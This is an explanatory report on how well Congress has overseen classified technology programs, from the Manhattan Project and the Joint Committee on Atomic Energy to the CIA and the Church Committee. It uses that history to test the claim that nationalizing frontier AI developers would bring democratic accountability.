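# How well elected legislatures oversee classified technology programs

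## What is claimed for nationalization, and how can the claim be tested?

Democratic governments have developed some of their most powerful technologies in secret. The United States built the atomic bomb this way, followed by spy satellites, stealth aircraft and systems for intercepting communications in bulk. These are classified technology programs, whose details, cost or even existence the government can legally withhold from the public. Voters cannot monitor such programs themselves, so they rely on the legislators they elect, and in practice on the few who sit on the relevant committees. This work is called legislative oversight, and it includes finding out what the executive branch is doing, judging it and, where necessary, changing it.

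How well legislatures oversee classified technology programs has started to matter for artificial intelligence. A handful of private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, build the most capable AI systems, often called frontier AI. Some politicians and writers want to nationalize this work, meaning that the government would own or directly control the companies or projects that develop these systems. Their reasons include a fairer split of the profits, better protection against foreign spies, and democratic control. Of these, only the claim about democratic control can be tested against the history of secret programs.

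### The accountability argument

A private AI developer answers to its owners. People who fear what it is building but own no stake in it have no say beyond what general law provides. OpenAI and Anthropic have governance structures that in theory put their mission ahead of profit. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan E. Sanders doubt that anyone thinks the companies really operate that way, and describe both as captured by market incentives. Investors have not been strict supervisors either. Anthropic warned in the filing for its public share offering that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". Kornbluh (2026) complains in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that the company still went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

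A state program would answer to elected officials, and through them to voters. The president appoints and can dismiss the head of an executive agency. Congress funds the agency, normally every year, and can attach conditions to the money. So a manager who ran the program recklessly could lose the job or the budget, and officials who let it happen could lose the next election. This requires only that the people with power over the program have reason to fear the voters, not that they be wise. A company's investors have no such reason. Ownership would also let the government decide what to build, a choice that regulators, who can forbid a product, mostly leave to companies.

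Advocates differ on how much ownership this calls for. The best-known proposal, from Senator Bernie Sanders (not Schneier's co-author of the same surname), is for half. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* (June 2026), he asked who would own and control a future shaped by AI. Under his plan, the government would use voting shares and equal representation on each company's board "to block decisions that hurt our citizens". Schneier (2026) quotes this passage in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, where he sympathizes with the goal but recommends another way to achieve it.

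In August, Schneier and Sanders went further. They proposed that if the stock market rejects OpenAI and Anthropic, the government should turn both into agencies, running the research side like the US national laboratories and the data centers like public utilities. They argue that Congress could supervise the work more rigorously than venture capital has, and that the models could become open and transparent. On October 30, the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman called for nationalization outright in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). He attacks a draft bill that Anthropic supports. On his reading, regulators would block a model under the bill only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or about $1 billion in damage. He argues that a few "oligarchs" are setting such terms for a public with "no visibility into the labs".

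Other advocates start from national security. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the firm Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists about how the government might run a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every task. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) want the project's leaders to answer to elected representatives, as the armed forces do, but they do not assume this would happen by itself. They write that traditional checks and balances "weren't designed for this", and that a political appointee running the project on a four-year term might hold more power than any leader in history. They do not say how to keep that person accountable, and leave the question to the project's designers.

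Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (June 8, 2026), written for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, rejects both "hard" nationalization (outright government ownership) and "soft" nationalization (equity stakes or profit-sharing partnerships). Thierer mainly objects that officials would replace competition with political decisions. He also predicts cronyism, and cites reports by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, on political meddling in state-owned companies. He accepts that politicians would have power over a nationalized developer, but considers this a drawback. From the left, Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) describes AI as a tool for cheapening labor and concentrating power, and argues that a change of owner would not alter this.

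A third doubt is that "elected officials" covers both the president and Congress, who are rivals as often as partners. Cash (2026), in *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?*, asks who gets to govern AI and why President Trump seems to believe that he alone should. A program could answer closely to the president and tell Congress very little, and its defenders could still call it democratically controlled. For the accountability argument to hold, the legislature has to do most of the checking, because the president would be in charge of the program.

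As of early December 2026, the US government owns no frontier AI developer. The Sanders bill has not become law, and Fortune (2026) judged it unlikely to. *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) describes talks about a 5% federal stake, but no deal has come to light. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Trump has spoken warmly of a public "partnership" in AI companies, but Kornbluh also quotes him declaring that the US opposes "anything to control" the technology.

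### What secrecy would do to the argument

The accountability argument assumes that legislators could oversee the program once the state took it over. That is a fair assumption for an unclassified program. Congress oversees highway building and cancer research with uneven skill, but nobody stops it from examining them. A frontier AI program would probably be different, because the executive would probably classify much of it.

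How much of the work would be secret depends on why the government took over. Schneier and Sanders picture something close to a public research institute, where much of the work could be open. A good deal might also stay open if the government took a half share in companies that went on trading. But the national laboratories that serve as Schneier and Sanders's model include Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons, as well as laboratories that publish most of what they do. A government that acted out of fear of China would lean toward the secrecy of Los Alamos. Harris and Harris regard the trained models as national security assets that foreign spies are already stealing, and they conclude that information behind the project's major decisions "will have to be closely held". They recognize that keeping the project secure requires putting a small group in control of the technology, which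 is what they most fear. Ackerman's complaint about visibility applies here too, since the public can see into a classified laboratory no more easily than into a private one.

Classification is an official decision that releasing certain information would damage national security. In the United States, officials with authority delegated by the president make that decision. A 2009 executive order set out three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, based on how much damage the officials expect. A separate statute covers nuclear weapons design. To read a classified document, a person ordinarily needs a clearance at its level, which follows a background investigation, and a "need to know", meaning that the document's holder judges that the person requires it for official work. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance therefore cannot browse other people's projects. Members of Congress need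 no clearance, because access comes with the office, but need to know still limits what each of them sees, and separate rules govern whom the executive must tell about the most sensitive programs. A legislator who learns a secret generally cannot repeat it to constituents, or even to most colleagues.

Congress normally controls an agency with five main tools. It passes laws that define what the agency may do, and it approves the agency's funding. Its committees hold hearings and can compel witnesses to appear. The Senate confirms or rejects the president's nominees for top posts. Auditors, mainly from the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, check how the agency spends its money and whether its programs do what it promised.

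Secrecy weakens a legislature's control over budgets the least, because a committee can cut funding in a closed room with the same effect as in public. Auditors with clearances can also work in secret, provided that the agency lets them in. Secrecy weakens hearings more. Witnesses may speak more frankly behind closed doors, but much of the force of a hearing comes from the embarrassment of answering badly on television. In a confirmation fight, a senator who opposes a nominee because of something secret cannot say what it was. Secrecy also hampers lawmaking, because a bill needs a majority in both chambers and most members would have to vote on a program they know almost nothing about.

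Congress also depends heavily on outsiders. A committee looks into a problem only after reporters, scientists, rival firms, people who sue or disgruntled employees notice it and complain. Political scientists call this "fire alarm" oversight, and it saves legislators from having to monitor every agency themselves. Few people are able to report problems in a secret program, and those who do may go to prison for it. The last tool, the election, depends entirely on publicity.

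### Four tests

Four questions can be put to any arrangement for overseeing a secret program.

- Access: does anyone tell the overseers? An arrangement fails here if an agency trains a new model for breaking into foreign computer networks and no committee hears of it until a newspaper does.
- Understanding: can they judge what they learn? It fails here if legislators receive a page of safety-test scores and cannot say whether the scores ought to worry them.
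- Power: can they change the program? It fails here if a senator objects during a briefing, may not discuss the matter with staff or colleagues afterwards, and the program carries on as before.
- Answerability: can voters judge the result? It fails here if a committee waves through a reckless project, the project goes wrong out of sight, and every member wins re-election from people who never heard of it.

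The first three tests partly build on one another. Legislators can hardly understand a program they do not know about, and if they have power over a program without understanding it, they are as likely to do harm as good. Answerability is separate, because a diligent committee with full access, expert staff and firm control of the budget would pass the first three tests, yet the public might still be unable to tell it from a negligent one. The accountability argument needs all four because its final step depends on elections.

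Legislative oversight of classified programs does not have to be perfect to support the case for nationalization. The comparison is between state control and private control, so legislators need only be able to see and do more about a nationalized program than about a private developer. A poor record for secret oversight would weaken the case for nationalization, but it would not show that the present arrangement is any better.

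### Why intelligence and weapons programs are the nearest precedent

Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories, as Schneier and Sanders point out. These are useful examples of public ownership, but they offer little evidence of how a legislature would supervise a secret program at the frontier. The closest match for that is the long record of atomic weapons, spy satellites, surveillance systems and secret aircraft. These programs were also technically difficult, and adversaries badly wanted to copy them. Most of the people who understood them worked inside the programs or for their contractors, so legislators had to get their facts from the agencies they were meant to check. Harris and Harris used the same precedent in looking for a model of oversight, and consulted specialists in nuclear deterrence about who may order what, and with whose consent.

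The match is not exact, and some of the differences would help overseers. A government could hardly conceal the existence of a frontier AI program. Everyone Harris and Harris asked about this, including intelligence officials and energy experts, agreed that the data centers' electricity use would reveal it. Legislators would at least know to ask about the program. The technology also has an enormous civilian market, and the Harrises want an "offramp" to bring the project's discoveries to ordinary businesses. If that happened, outside researchers could test some of the products and learn something about the work behind them, which they could not do with a warhead.

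Other differences would make oversight harder. The operator of a nuclear weapon has few choices, roughly where to aim and whether to launch, so an overseer who knows the arsenal and the launch rules knows a great deal. An AI system takes instructions in ordinary language and can do countless things, so a committee could have a complete list of the government's models and not know what officials were using them for. Speed is another problem. Schneier and Sanders observe that a frontier model loses its value within months, when a newer one appears, while Congress mostly works to an annual budget, so a program could train, use and replace a system between one appropriation and the next.

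Automation may also reduce the number of people involved. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, employed well over 100,000 people. Harris and Harris expect AI to take over so much of the research that a few people, or even one, could control a laboratory's most advanced work. That would leave fewer insiders who might refuse an order or testify to a committee. They also suggest that whoever controls a sufficiently capable system might use it to deceive or persuade the officials who are supposed to restrain them, which was not possible in the older programs.

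## How did Congress oversee the atomic bomb program?

During the Second World War, a handful of congressional leaders arranged funding for the atomic bomb and asked little about how the Army spent it. From 1946 to 1977, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, a single committee drawn from both chambers, followed the program so closely that its members often helped to run it.

### Paying for the bomb, 1942 to 1945

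In late 1942 Vannevar Bush, the engineer who coordinated wartime science for President Roosevelt, estimated that building a bomb would cost about $400 million, most of which would have to come from Congress. He advised Roosevelt that defending the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" and that Roosevelt should instead ask for a sum to spend at his own discretion. *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (Wellerstein, 2011) quotes this advice and adds that Bush also doubted whether any such committee would see the bomb as more than science fiction. Roosevelt approved $500 million before the end of the year, according to the official history *The Manhattan Project*. The final cost was about $2 billion.

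General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who directed the Manhattan Project, later explained that the War Department could at first pay for it with money it already had, without asking Congress for new funds. *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States* (Pry, 2010) quotes his account at length. Most of the money came from two budget headings, "Engineer Service, Army" and "Expediting Production", which also covered ordinary war work. Wartime appropriations were lump sums with few separate items, so legislators might notice that a total was large but could not see why.

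This stopped working in 1944, when the project needed new money for the budget year that began in July. Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army Chief of Staff General George Marshall, and Bush then briefed seven congressional leaders. Three were from the House: Speaker Sam Rayburn, Majority Leader John McCormack, and Minority Leader Joseph Martin. The other four were the Senate party leaders, Alben Barkley and Wallace White, and the senior member from each party on the Senate's military appropriations subcommittee, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges.

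By Groves's account, Stimson told the House leaders about past spending, future needs and the construction schedule. Marshall explained how the bomb fitted into the strategy for the war, and Bush described the science and what the weapon might do. The leaders approved "without reservation" and said that the department need not explain anything further to the Appropriations Committee. They also agreed that the department would tell Rayburn in advance how it would insert its requests in the bill, and Rayburn would tell McCormack and Martin. The three would then tell a few appropriators that they had discussed these items with Stimson and Marshall, and that nobody should question the items.

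Senator Millard Tydings recalled in 1947 that when Marshall asked committee members for a billion dollars and asked them not to inquire what it was for, they asked whether a billion would be enough. The story is probably embellished, but a document from the time suggests it is close to the truth. In February 1945, Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson reported to Stimson on a closed session with the House subcommittee that handled requests for extra money during the year. Patterson (1945) writes in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* that he told the members the project had cost $1.2 billion so far and was vital to winning the war. They asked several more questions, which he declined to answer, and raised no objection.

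Historians do not entirely agree on who in Congress knew about the project. In a 1961 study of the Joint Committee, Green and Rosenthal wrote that the chairmen of the Appropriations and Military Affairs committees in both chambers had passed the hidden requests and learned the project's secrets in the process. Patterson's memorandum fits Groves's version better. In it, Patterson suggests that Stimson consult the leaders he had already spoken to "and also the chairmen of the Appropriations Committees", which would be odd wording if the chairmen had already known everything.

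### Legislators who asked questions

Inquiries by members outside this small circle failed. Senator Harry Truman led a special committee that investigated waste and mismanagement in the war effort. When the committee decided to inspect the project's site at Pasco, Washington, which made plutonium for the bomb, the War Department refused to let it in. Stimson persuaded Truman to drop the inquiry until the war was over. Even as vice president, Truman received no full briefing until Roosevelt's death made him president.

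Representative Albert Engel of Michigan, who sat on the House subcommittee that approved the Army's money, was harder to put off. He had heard stories of waste and wanted to see the project for himself. Patterson talked him out of a visit in 1944. A year later Engel wrote to Stimson, and Patterson rebuked him for dictating such a letter to a stenographer. On February 24, 1945, Patterson and Groves met Engel and two colleagues, John Taber and Richard Wigglesworth. Patterson told them that the project was the department's most secret and important, that leading scientists and companies supported it, and that he himself did not know its nature. Engel replied that he had a duty to find out what public money was buying and would demand an investigation unless he learned more.

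Patterson recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of what the Army had spent on land, housing, roads and factories, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being". Those figures would help a legislator catch a dishonest builder, but he could not learn from them what the factories made. Patterson also proposed that congressional leaders choose two senators and two representatives of "outstanding discretion" to tour the two main plants. House appropriators visited Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, later in 1945. By then the Army had spent more than half of the eventual $2 billion.

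Engel got this far because he could threaten a public quarrel that would have drawn attention to the project. The department wanted its money that week, and the House was about to debate the bill. The 1944 briefings also came about because the department needed money. Stimson briefed the leaders around the time that the existing funds would no longer be enough.

The seven congressional leaders supplied the money for the bomb, but nothing in Groves's account suggests that they checked how he spent it, or that they could have asked anyone outside the project whether it was likely to work. Pry, however, credits them with overseeing the budget and argues that the bomb would have been impossible without Congress.

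Roosevelt's advisers had reasons to tell few legislators about the bomb. They feared that Germany might build one first, and Congress had a reputation for leaking. Wellerstein notes that Senator Truman partly worked out the project's purpose and told a constituent. But excluding legislators did not keep the project secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) counts more than 1,500 investigations of unauthorized disclosures, and Soviet spies inside the project took enough information to help Moscow start its own bomb program. The same article describes the Manhattan Project as the template for later secret programs, with its hidden budgets, its separation of workers into groups that knew little of one another's work, and its "minimal notification to Congress".

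### A committee to watch the atom

After Hiroshima, the War Department drafted a bill to put atomic energy under a powerful new commission. At a House hearing in October 1945, Representative Charles Clason asked Groves whether this would leave Congress "out of the picture except as regards appropriations", and Groves said yes. *A New Chilling Secret About the Manhattan Project* (Kaplan, 2023) reports that Groves also misled Congress after the war about the effects of radiation, at first out of ignorance and eventually on purpose.

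The bill lost momentum when Truman's advisers decided that it gave the military too much power and made the commissioners too hard for a president to remove. Truman privately withdrew his support, according to Hewlett and Anderson's official history of the Atomic Energy Commission. Senator Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut, had meanwhile secured a special Senate committee on atomic energy and used it to write a rival bill. Truman signed McMahon's bill as the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946. It gave the bomb program to the Atomic Energy Commission, an agency led by five civilians, and created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee the commission.

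Neither chamber said much about the committee in debate, and the act did not specify whether a senator or a representative would chair it. Green and Rosenthal thought that the drafters might have had in mind the wartime arrangement, in which a few senior men from both chambers had handled the matter among themselves and kept quiet about it. The new committee had far more power than that group. The Congressional Research Service's October 2004 study, *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, gives the fullest account of how the committee used its powers.

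### How the committee's powers worked

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had nine members from each chamber, with no more than five of each nine from the same party. Every bill that mainly concerned atomic energy had to go to it. Normally, separate House and Senate committees work on a subject, and a conference committee negotiates a compromise when their chambers pass different versions of a bill, so an agency that loses at one stage can try again at another. The Joint Committee sent the same bill and report to both chambers, and between 1958 and 1977 only four of its annual bills for the Atomic Energy Commission needed a conference. Even then, the negotiators for both chambers came from the Joint Committee. The commission's only serious alternative to the Joint Committee was the appropriations committees.

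The act also required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". In practice, "currently" mattered more than "fully", because the committee insisted on hearing about decisions while the commission was still making them. Members could then argue with officials before anyone had signed a contract or publicly committed the government. In 1954 Congress extended the duty to the Defense Department's atomic work and required every other agency to answer the committee's questions about atomic energy. Because these duties were in a statute, an agency could not dismiss them as a rule Congress had made for itself.

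The committee tested its right to information when Lewis Strauss, who became chairman of the commission in 1953 and also advised President Eisenhower, withheld some matters, saying that his advice to the president was confidential. Senator Clinton Anderson led a long fight against him, and in 1958 Strauss declined a second term. The committee's senators, who held the confirmation hearings for new commissioners, approved his successor, John McCone, only after he promised to follow the committee's view of how to run the commission. McCone kept this promise to the point of sometimes opposing Eisenhower's budget policy.

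The Joint Committee needed staff and members who understood the subject well enough to use what it learned. A 1946 law limited most committees to four professional staff and six clerks, but the Joint Committee could hire whomever it thought necessary and set their pay. It averaged about 20 staff and could also borrow people and facilities from the agencies. Members had time to learn the subject because their service had no term limit and senators could join without giving up another major committee. Chet Holifield and Melvin Price, two of the original members in 1946, were still on the committee in 1974.

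The Joint Committee gained control over money more slowly. Congress usually funds a program in two steps. One committee authorizes it, approving the program and its limits, and another appropriates the money. The 1946 act authorized the commission's work permanently, so officials did not have to seek permission every year. From 1954 they needed the Joint Committee's approval for new construction, and from 1963 they needed it for everything the commission did. The Joint Committee never controlled appropriations. Up to three of its senators could sit with the Senate Appropriations Committee when it considered atomic funding, but the House Appropriations Committee refused any such arrangement.

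The committee's other unusual power was the legislative veto, which lets Congress, or part of it, block an executive decision without passing a new law. From 1951, before the commission could share secret atomic data with another country, it had to submit the plan to the committee and wait 30 days while Congress was in session, which gave members time to stop it. Later laws applied similar waiting periods to decisions on what atomic information to classify, agreements with other countries, long-term electricity contracts and certain payments to contractors. The committee seldom had to use its veto, because officials who knew it could object tended to reach agreement with it first.

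Congress could not give a new committee this power today. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case, the Supreme Court struck down a veto that a single chamber had used to overturn an executive decision. The Court held that, under the Constitution, Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill through both chambers and sending it to the president. To stop a secret exchange of technology now, Congress would have to pass a bill and, if the president vetoed it, override the veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Congress may still require an agency to notify it and wait before acting. The Congressional Research Service also suggests putting instructions in the reports that accompany spending bills, since an agency that ignores them puts its next budget at some risk.

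The committee's strength came only partly from the statute. Green and Rosenthal describe it as fairly passive from 1947 to 1949, though it already had its right to information, its staff and its monopoly on bills. It became assertive only in late 1949, the year of the first Soviet atomic test, and won most of its disputes with the executive in the later 1950s. Its strength also depended on unity. In 1973 the commission's new chair, Dixy Lee Ray, reorganized her staff without the committee's consent. Members disagreed about whether to object, and her changes stood.

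### How oversight turned into advocacy

Green and Rosenthal thought the essence of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was its "positive sense of mission". Its members wanted more nuclear weapons and more nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission, which they oversaw, wanted the same but was more cautious, and from 1949 the committee urged it to expand. One scholar credited the committee with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, with nearly all progress on civilian nuclear power, and with saving the first nuclear submarine from admirals who opposed it. The committee wrote projects into law over the executive's opposition and refused to accept budget ceilings that ruled out programs it liked. When the House Appropriations Committee criticized the commission's spending, the Joint Committee generally defended the commission, and it once kept the Senate sitting until dawn to save part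 of the budget.

Green and Rosenthal judged that with ordinary committees in charge, the country would have spent substantially less on atomic energy and ended up with less advanced technology. They meant this partly as praise for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, but it also implies that the most powerful overseer in the history of Congress made the program bigger. Elected legislators are entitled to want a larger arsenal, and many voters in the early Cold War probably wanted one too, so this was not necessarily a failure of democracy. But the committee also had a near monopoly on the information and the bills, so a legislator who suspected that the program was too large or too dangerous had few other places in Congress to raise the concern and little evidence to support it.

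Some committee members grew uneasy about how close they were to the commission. Representative Craig Hosmer said in 1960 that there was only a "shadowy and blurred understanding" of which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the commission. Senator Stuart Symington of Missouri, who joined in 1971, was shocked at the influence that Vice Admiral Hyman Rickover, the head of the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, had within the committee. Rickover was seeking billions of dollars for nuclear ships and submarines, and some of the committee's staff seemed to support him.

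Senator Stuart Symington joined the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy because he could not get information about atomic weapons any other way. He had served on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years and led a Foreign Relations subcommittee, but the military had refused to tell that subcommittee where the United States kept atomic weapons overseas. According to a 1973 press report, he learned how many weapons there were, where they were and how the Pentagon bought them only after he joined the Joint Committee. The report also said the committee used secrecy to increase its own power. Since 1954, the committee had been able to classify information it produced itself.

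In July 1974 Symington introduced a bill to make the committee's senators report to the Senate on nuclear weapons and policy twice in each session. The committee replaced this with an annual report to both chambers, unclassified as far as was practical, and Congress passed that version. It had taken 28 years and a law for the other members of Congress to get a regular summary from their own committee. The Office of Management and Budget's *Enrolled Bill S. 3802* (1974), a file prepared for President Ford, explains that "many members of Congress feel inadequately informed" about the subject. The committee and the commission disagreed, at least partly, and pointed to a long list of published hearings and reports. These contained a great deal about reactors, uranium and the commission's budget, but Symington's complaint was about the weapons, and an unclassified report could answer only some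 of it.

### Abolition and two readings

Disputes over civilian nuclear power led Congress to abolish the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. As utilities built reactors around the country in the 1960s and 1970s, people who lived near them began to worry about accidents and waste. Critics argued that an agency could not both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety, and Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The same objection applied to the committee. Its members no longer agreed, and some wanted it to cover all kinds of energy. House committees took over parts of its jurisdiction. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called it a "huckster" for the nuclear industry. House Democrats stripped it of most of its power in January 1977, and both chambers abolished it in August.

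In July 2004, the 9/11 Commission reported that congressional oversight of intelligence was "dysfunctional". It recommended that Congress either set up a joint committee like the one that had overseen atomic energy, or have the House and Senate each give a single committee the power both to authorize intelligence programs and to fund them. A small committee with long-serving members, like the one for atomic energy, could have kept secrets and learned about intelligence work, and agencies could not have played one committee off against another. The Senate changed its committee rules that October but did not adopt the joint committee.

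On the less flattering reading, the Joint Committee was no longer a separate check on the executive. Green and Rosenthal called it a "legislative-administrative hybrid" and found that it settled many important questions by negotiating privately with the executive, without real debate in public or in Congress. The rest of Congress received one finished bill and nearly always passed it.

The habits that made the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy powerful also drew it into the work of the Atomic Energy Commission. Members who hear of a decision early enough to change it share responsibility for the result and are likely to defend it later. Any close overseer runs this risk, but shared enthusiasm for the technology and the lack of a rival committee made it much worse here. A successor might keep more distance if its members disagreed about the technology and it had a duty to report to the rest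 of Congress. It might also win fewer fights, since the old committee was strongest when its members agreed.

The Congressional Research Service doubted that Congress could recreate the Joint Committee. A successor would lack the legislative veto, and it would face presidents more willing to withhold information and colleagues less willing to defer to it. It would also have to work with House and Senate majorities from different parties, which the Joint Committee never did. Most tellingly, the study noted that the House and Senate intelligence committees have had the same right to be "fully and currently informed" since the 1970s. If the 9/11 Commission's criticism of intelligence oversight was correct, that right does little by itself to make oversight effective.

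### How the two arrangements score

| Test | Wartime leaders, 1942–1945 | Joint Committee, 1946–1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Poor: seven leaders, told when the Army needed new money | Excellent for 18 members, poor for the other 500 or so |
| Understanding | Poor: the project's own leaders supplied the facts | Strong on the technology, slow to take its dangers seriously |
| Power | Real, through the budget, but hardly used | Very strong, and used mainly to expand the program |
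| Answerability | None until the bombing of Hiroshima | Weak on weapons, better on civilian reactors |

Bush would have disputed the low mark for Congress's wartime understanding of the program. In a 1949 book he argued that a small-town lawyer in Congress could judge a military program without being a specialist, because successful politicians know whom to trust. Congress had paid for the bomb, he wrote, because members trusted their leaders and the leaders trusted Stimson. The bomb did work, but if Stimson had been honestly mistaken, the seven leaders would have had no way to tell until the money was gone.

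During the war, voters had almost no way to hold elected officials answerable for the bomb project. Roosevelt and the entire House stood for election in November 1944, when almost no voter knew the project existed. The Joint Committee was more answerable, since Congress eventually abolished it in response to public criticism. But most of that criticism concerned reactors, radioactive waste and the spread of nuclear technology abroad, which people could read about and organize against. The number and location of American warheads, which had been secret even from Symington, played little part in the committee's abolition.

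## What did the Church Committee find, and what did it say of Congress?

Congress never watched the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) as closely as it watched the atomic weapons program. It created the CIA in 1947 and left oversight to a few senior members who already supervised the armed forces. In 1975 and 1976, a Senate committee led by Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat, investigated what the CIA and other intelligence agencies had done over the previous decades and why Congress had not stopped them.

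### A few senior members, 1947 to 1974

The Armed Services and Appropriations committees in each chamber had small CIA subcommittees, usually led by the chairman of the full committee. These subcommittees rarely met. Snider's *The Agency and the Hill*, a history the CIA published in 2008, reports that the Senate Armed Services subcommittee held one meeting in 1951 and none in 1971. The Senate Appropriations subcommittee met once in 1956 and not at all in 1957. In the early years each had only one or two staff, typically made no transcripts, and had nowhere to keep secret papers, so members' notes went back to the CIA for storage. The director raised the most sensitive matters privately with a chairman, sometimes over breakfast or at the chairman's home.

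Most of these men wanted congressional oversight of the CIA to stay limited. Representative John Taber complained in 1947 that he had dealt with 26 people in Congress just to fund the CIA's predecessor. Senator Mike Mansfield of Montana wanted a joint committee like the one for atomic energy, and in April 1956 he forced a debate on it. He asked Leverett Saltonstall, the senior Republican on Armed Services, how often the subcommittees heard from the CIA. Saltonstall said at least twice a year in one and once a year in the other. He said CIA officials were willing to talk, but members were reluctant to ask about subjects on which he personally "would rather not have" information. Richard Russell, the Armed Services chairman, had already written that Congress must take some of the CIA's work on faith. The Senate rejected Mansfield's proposal by 59 votes to 27.

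CIA officials pressed for more meetings, partly because they feared that Congress would otherwise impose something stricter. One House staff member wondered why they bothered, since the agency always got the money it asked for. The General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) gave up auditing the CIA in 1962 because the agency would not give it meaningful access.

The U-2 spy plane was the CIA's first great technical project. President Eisenhower approved it in late 1954 to photograph Soviet military sites from very high altitude. According to Snider, the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, told nobody in Congress until early 1956, when the plane was already in production. He then briefed Russell and Saltonstall and, on their advice, Taber and Clarence Cannon of House Appropriations. In July Eisenhower ordered Dulles to tell no one else. Some other members may have heard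 informally, and Cannon later said that his whole subcommittee knew. But CIA records contain no sign that any overseer questioned the program during its four years of flights.

On May 1, 1960, the Soviet Union shot down a U-2. The administration suggested that a weather research plane had strayed off course, and members of Congress who did not know the truth defended the story until the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that the pilot was alive. Speaker Sam Rayburn, one of the seven leaders briefed on the bomb in 1944, was angry that nobody had told him about the plane. Eisenhower took public responsibility for the program in general and let officials testify. But he did not want Congress to hear that he had approved particular flights, which members had been asking about.

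Congressional oversight of the U-2 was not much of a check on the executive branch. Nobody outside that branch had asked whether a flight less than two weeks before a summit with Khrushchev was worth the risk. The arrangement could still be called a success in other respects, because the four members who certainly knew had kept the secret and the U-2 had been very useful.

### How the inquiry began and got its documents

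In May 1973, during the Watergate scandal, the CIA's director James Schlesinger ordered employees to report anything the agency had done that might be improper. Their answers filled 693 pages and became known as the "Family Jewels". William Colby, whom President Nixon had chosen to succeed Schlesinger, told four legislators about the collection before his confirmation hearings. Senators John Stennis and Stuart Symington and Representative Edward Hébert accepted his assurance that the activities had ended. Representative Lucien Nedzi asked to read the collection but took no further action.

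On December 22, 1974, Seymour Hersh reported in the *New York Times* that the CIA had spied on opponents of the Vietnam War and other Americans. Days later, President Ford signed a law, since replaced, that required presidents to approve each covert action and report it to six committees. On January 27, 1975, the Senate voted 82 to 4 to investigate. It appointed six Democrats and five Republicans to the committee, none of whom led the old CIA subcommittees.

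Congress had normally learned about the CIA through testimony from its director. The Senate's Watergate investigators were the first to read documents from the agency's files and interview its employees, but their inquiry was fairly narrow. The Church Committee asked for documents and interviews on a much larger scale. CIA director William Colby thought stonewalling would fail and mostly cooperated, although the agency refused to identify its agents or safe houses. In 15 months the committee held 126 formal hearings, including 21 days of public hearings, and its staff conducted more than 800 interviews.

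The original documents mattered because agencies wrote misleading summaries. When the Justice Department examined the FBI's secret campaigns against political groups in 1974, it agreed to work from the FBI's summaries. One described an anonymous letter that might "drive a wedge" between a Chicago gang, the Blackstone Rangers, and the Black Panthers. According to the underlying memorandum, the letter would tell the gang's leader that the Panthers had ordered a "hit" on him, and might lead to reprisals. Although the department formally supervised the FBI, it saw most of these files for the first time when the committee requested them.

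The committee published its final report in April 1976, after the agencies had reviewed it for secrets. According to a note at the front of the Church Committee's *Foreign and Military Intelligence* (1976), the committee deleted three chapters, "Cover", "Espionage" and "Budgetary Oversight", at the agencies' request. The last covered how Congress had overseen the agencies' spending. Senators could read the full text in a classified version, but the public could not.

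### Telegrams, watch lists, letters and drugs

Several of the findings concerned technology or science that the agencies used on Americans. From 1945 to 1975, three telegraph companies gave the government copies of international telegrams in a program called SHAMROCK. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, took over the program when it was founded in 1952 and obtained millions of messages, many of them private ones to or from Americans. An NSA official told the committee's staff that the agency ended SHAMROCK in May 1975 mainly because the telegrams had lost their value and the Senate investigation had raised the risk of exposure. The committee's findings on accountability mention no legislator who had known about the program.

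From 1967 to 1973, in a program it called MINARET, the NSA also searched the communications it intercepted for names that other agencies supplied. The watch lists held about 1,200 American names over the years, not counting a separate list of suspected drug traffickers. NSA lawyers and managers ended the drug list themselves in June 1973, after deciding it looked more like police work than foreign intelligence. The other lists lasted until that autumn. By then the Supreme Court had ruled against wiretapping domestic groups without a warrant, and another court case threatened to reveal the lists' existence. In its findings on accountability, the committee again named nobody in Congress who knew. The NSA had concealed its interception program even from President Nixon.

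The CIA opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters between 1953 and 1973. It had told the Postmaster General in 1954 that it wanted to photograph the outsides of envelopes, and within about a year it was opening them without asking again. A later Postmaster General, when offered a briefing on the secret, said he would rather not know. In 1965 a Senate inquiry into surveillance, led by Edward Long of Missouri, came close to uncovering the program. The CIA considered suspending the program but dropped the idea when the chief postal inspector predicted that the inquiry would "soon cool off". Officials stopped in 1973 because, as the CIA's head of security testified, the project was illegal and the Watergate climate made it too dangerous.

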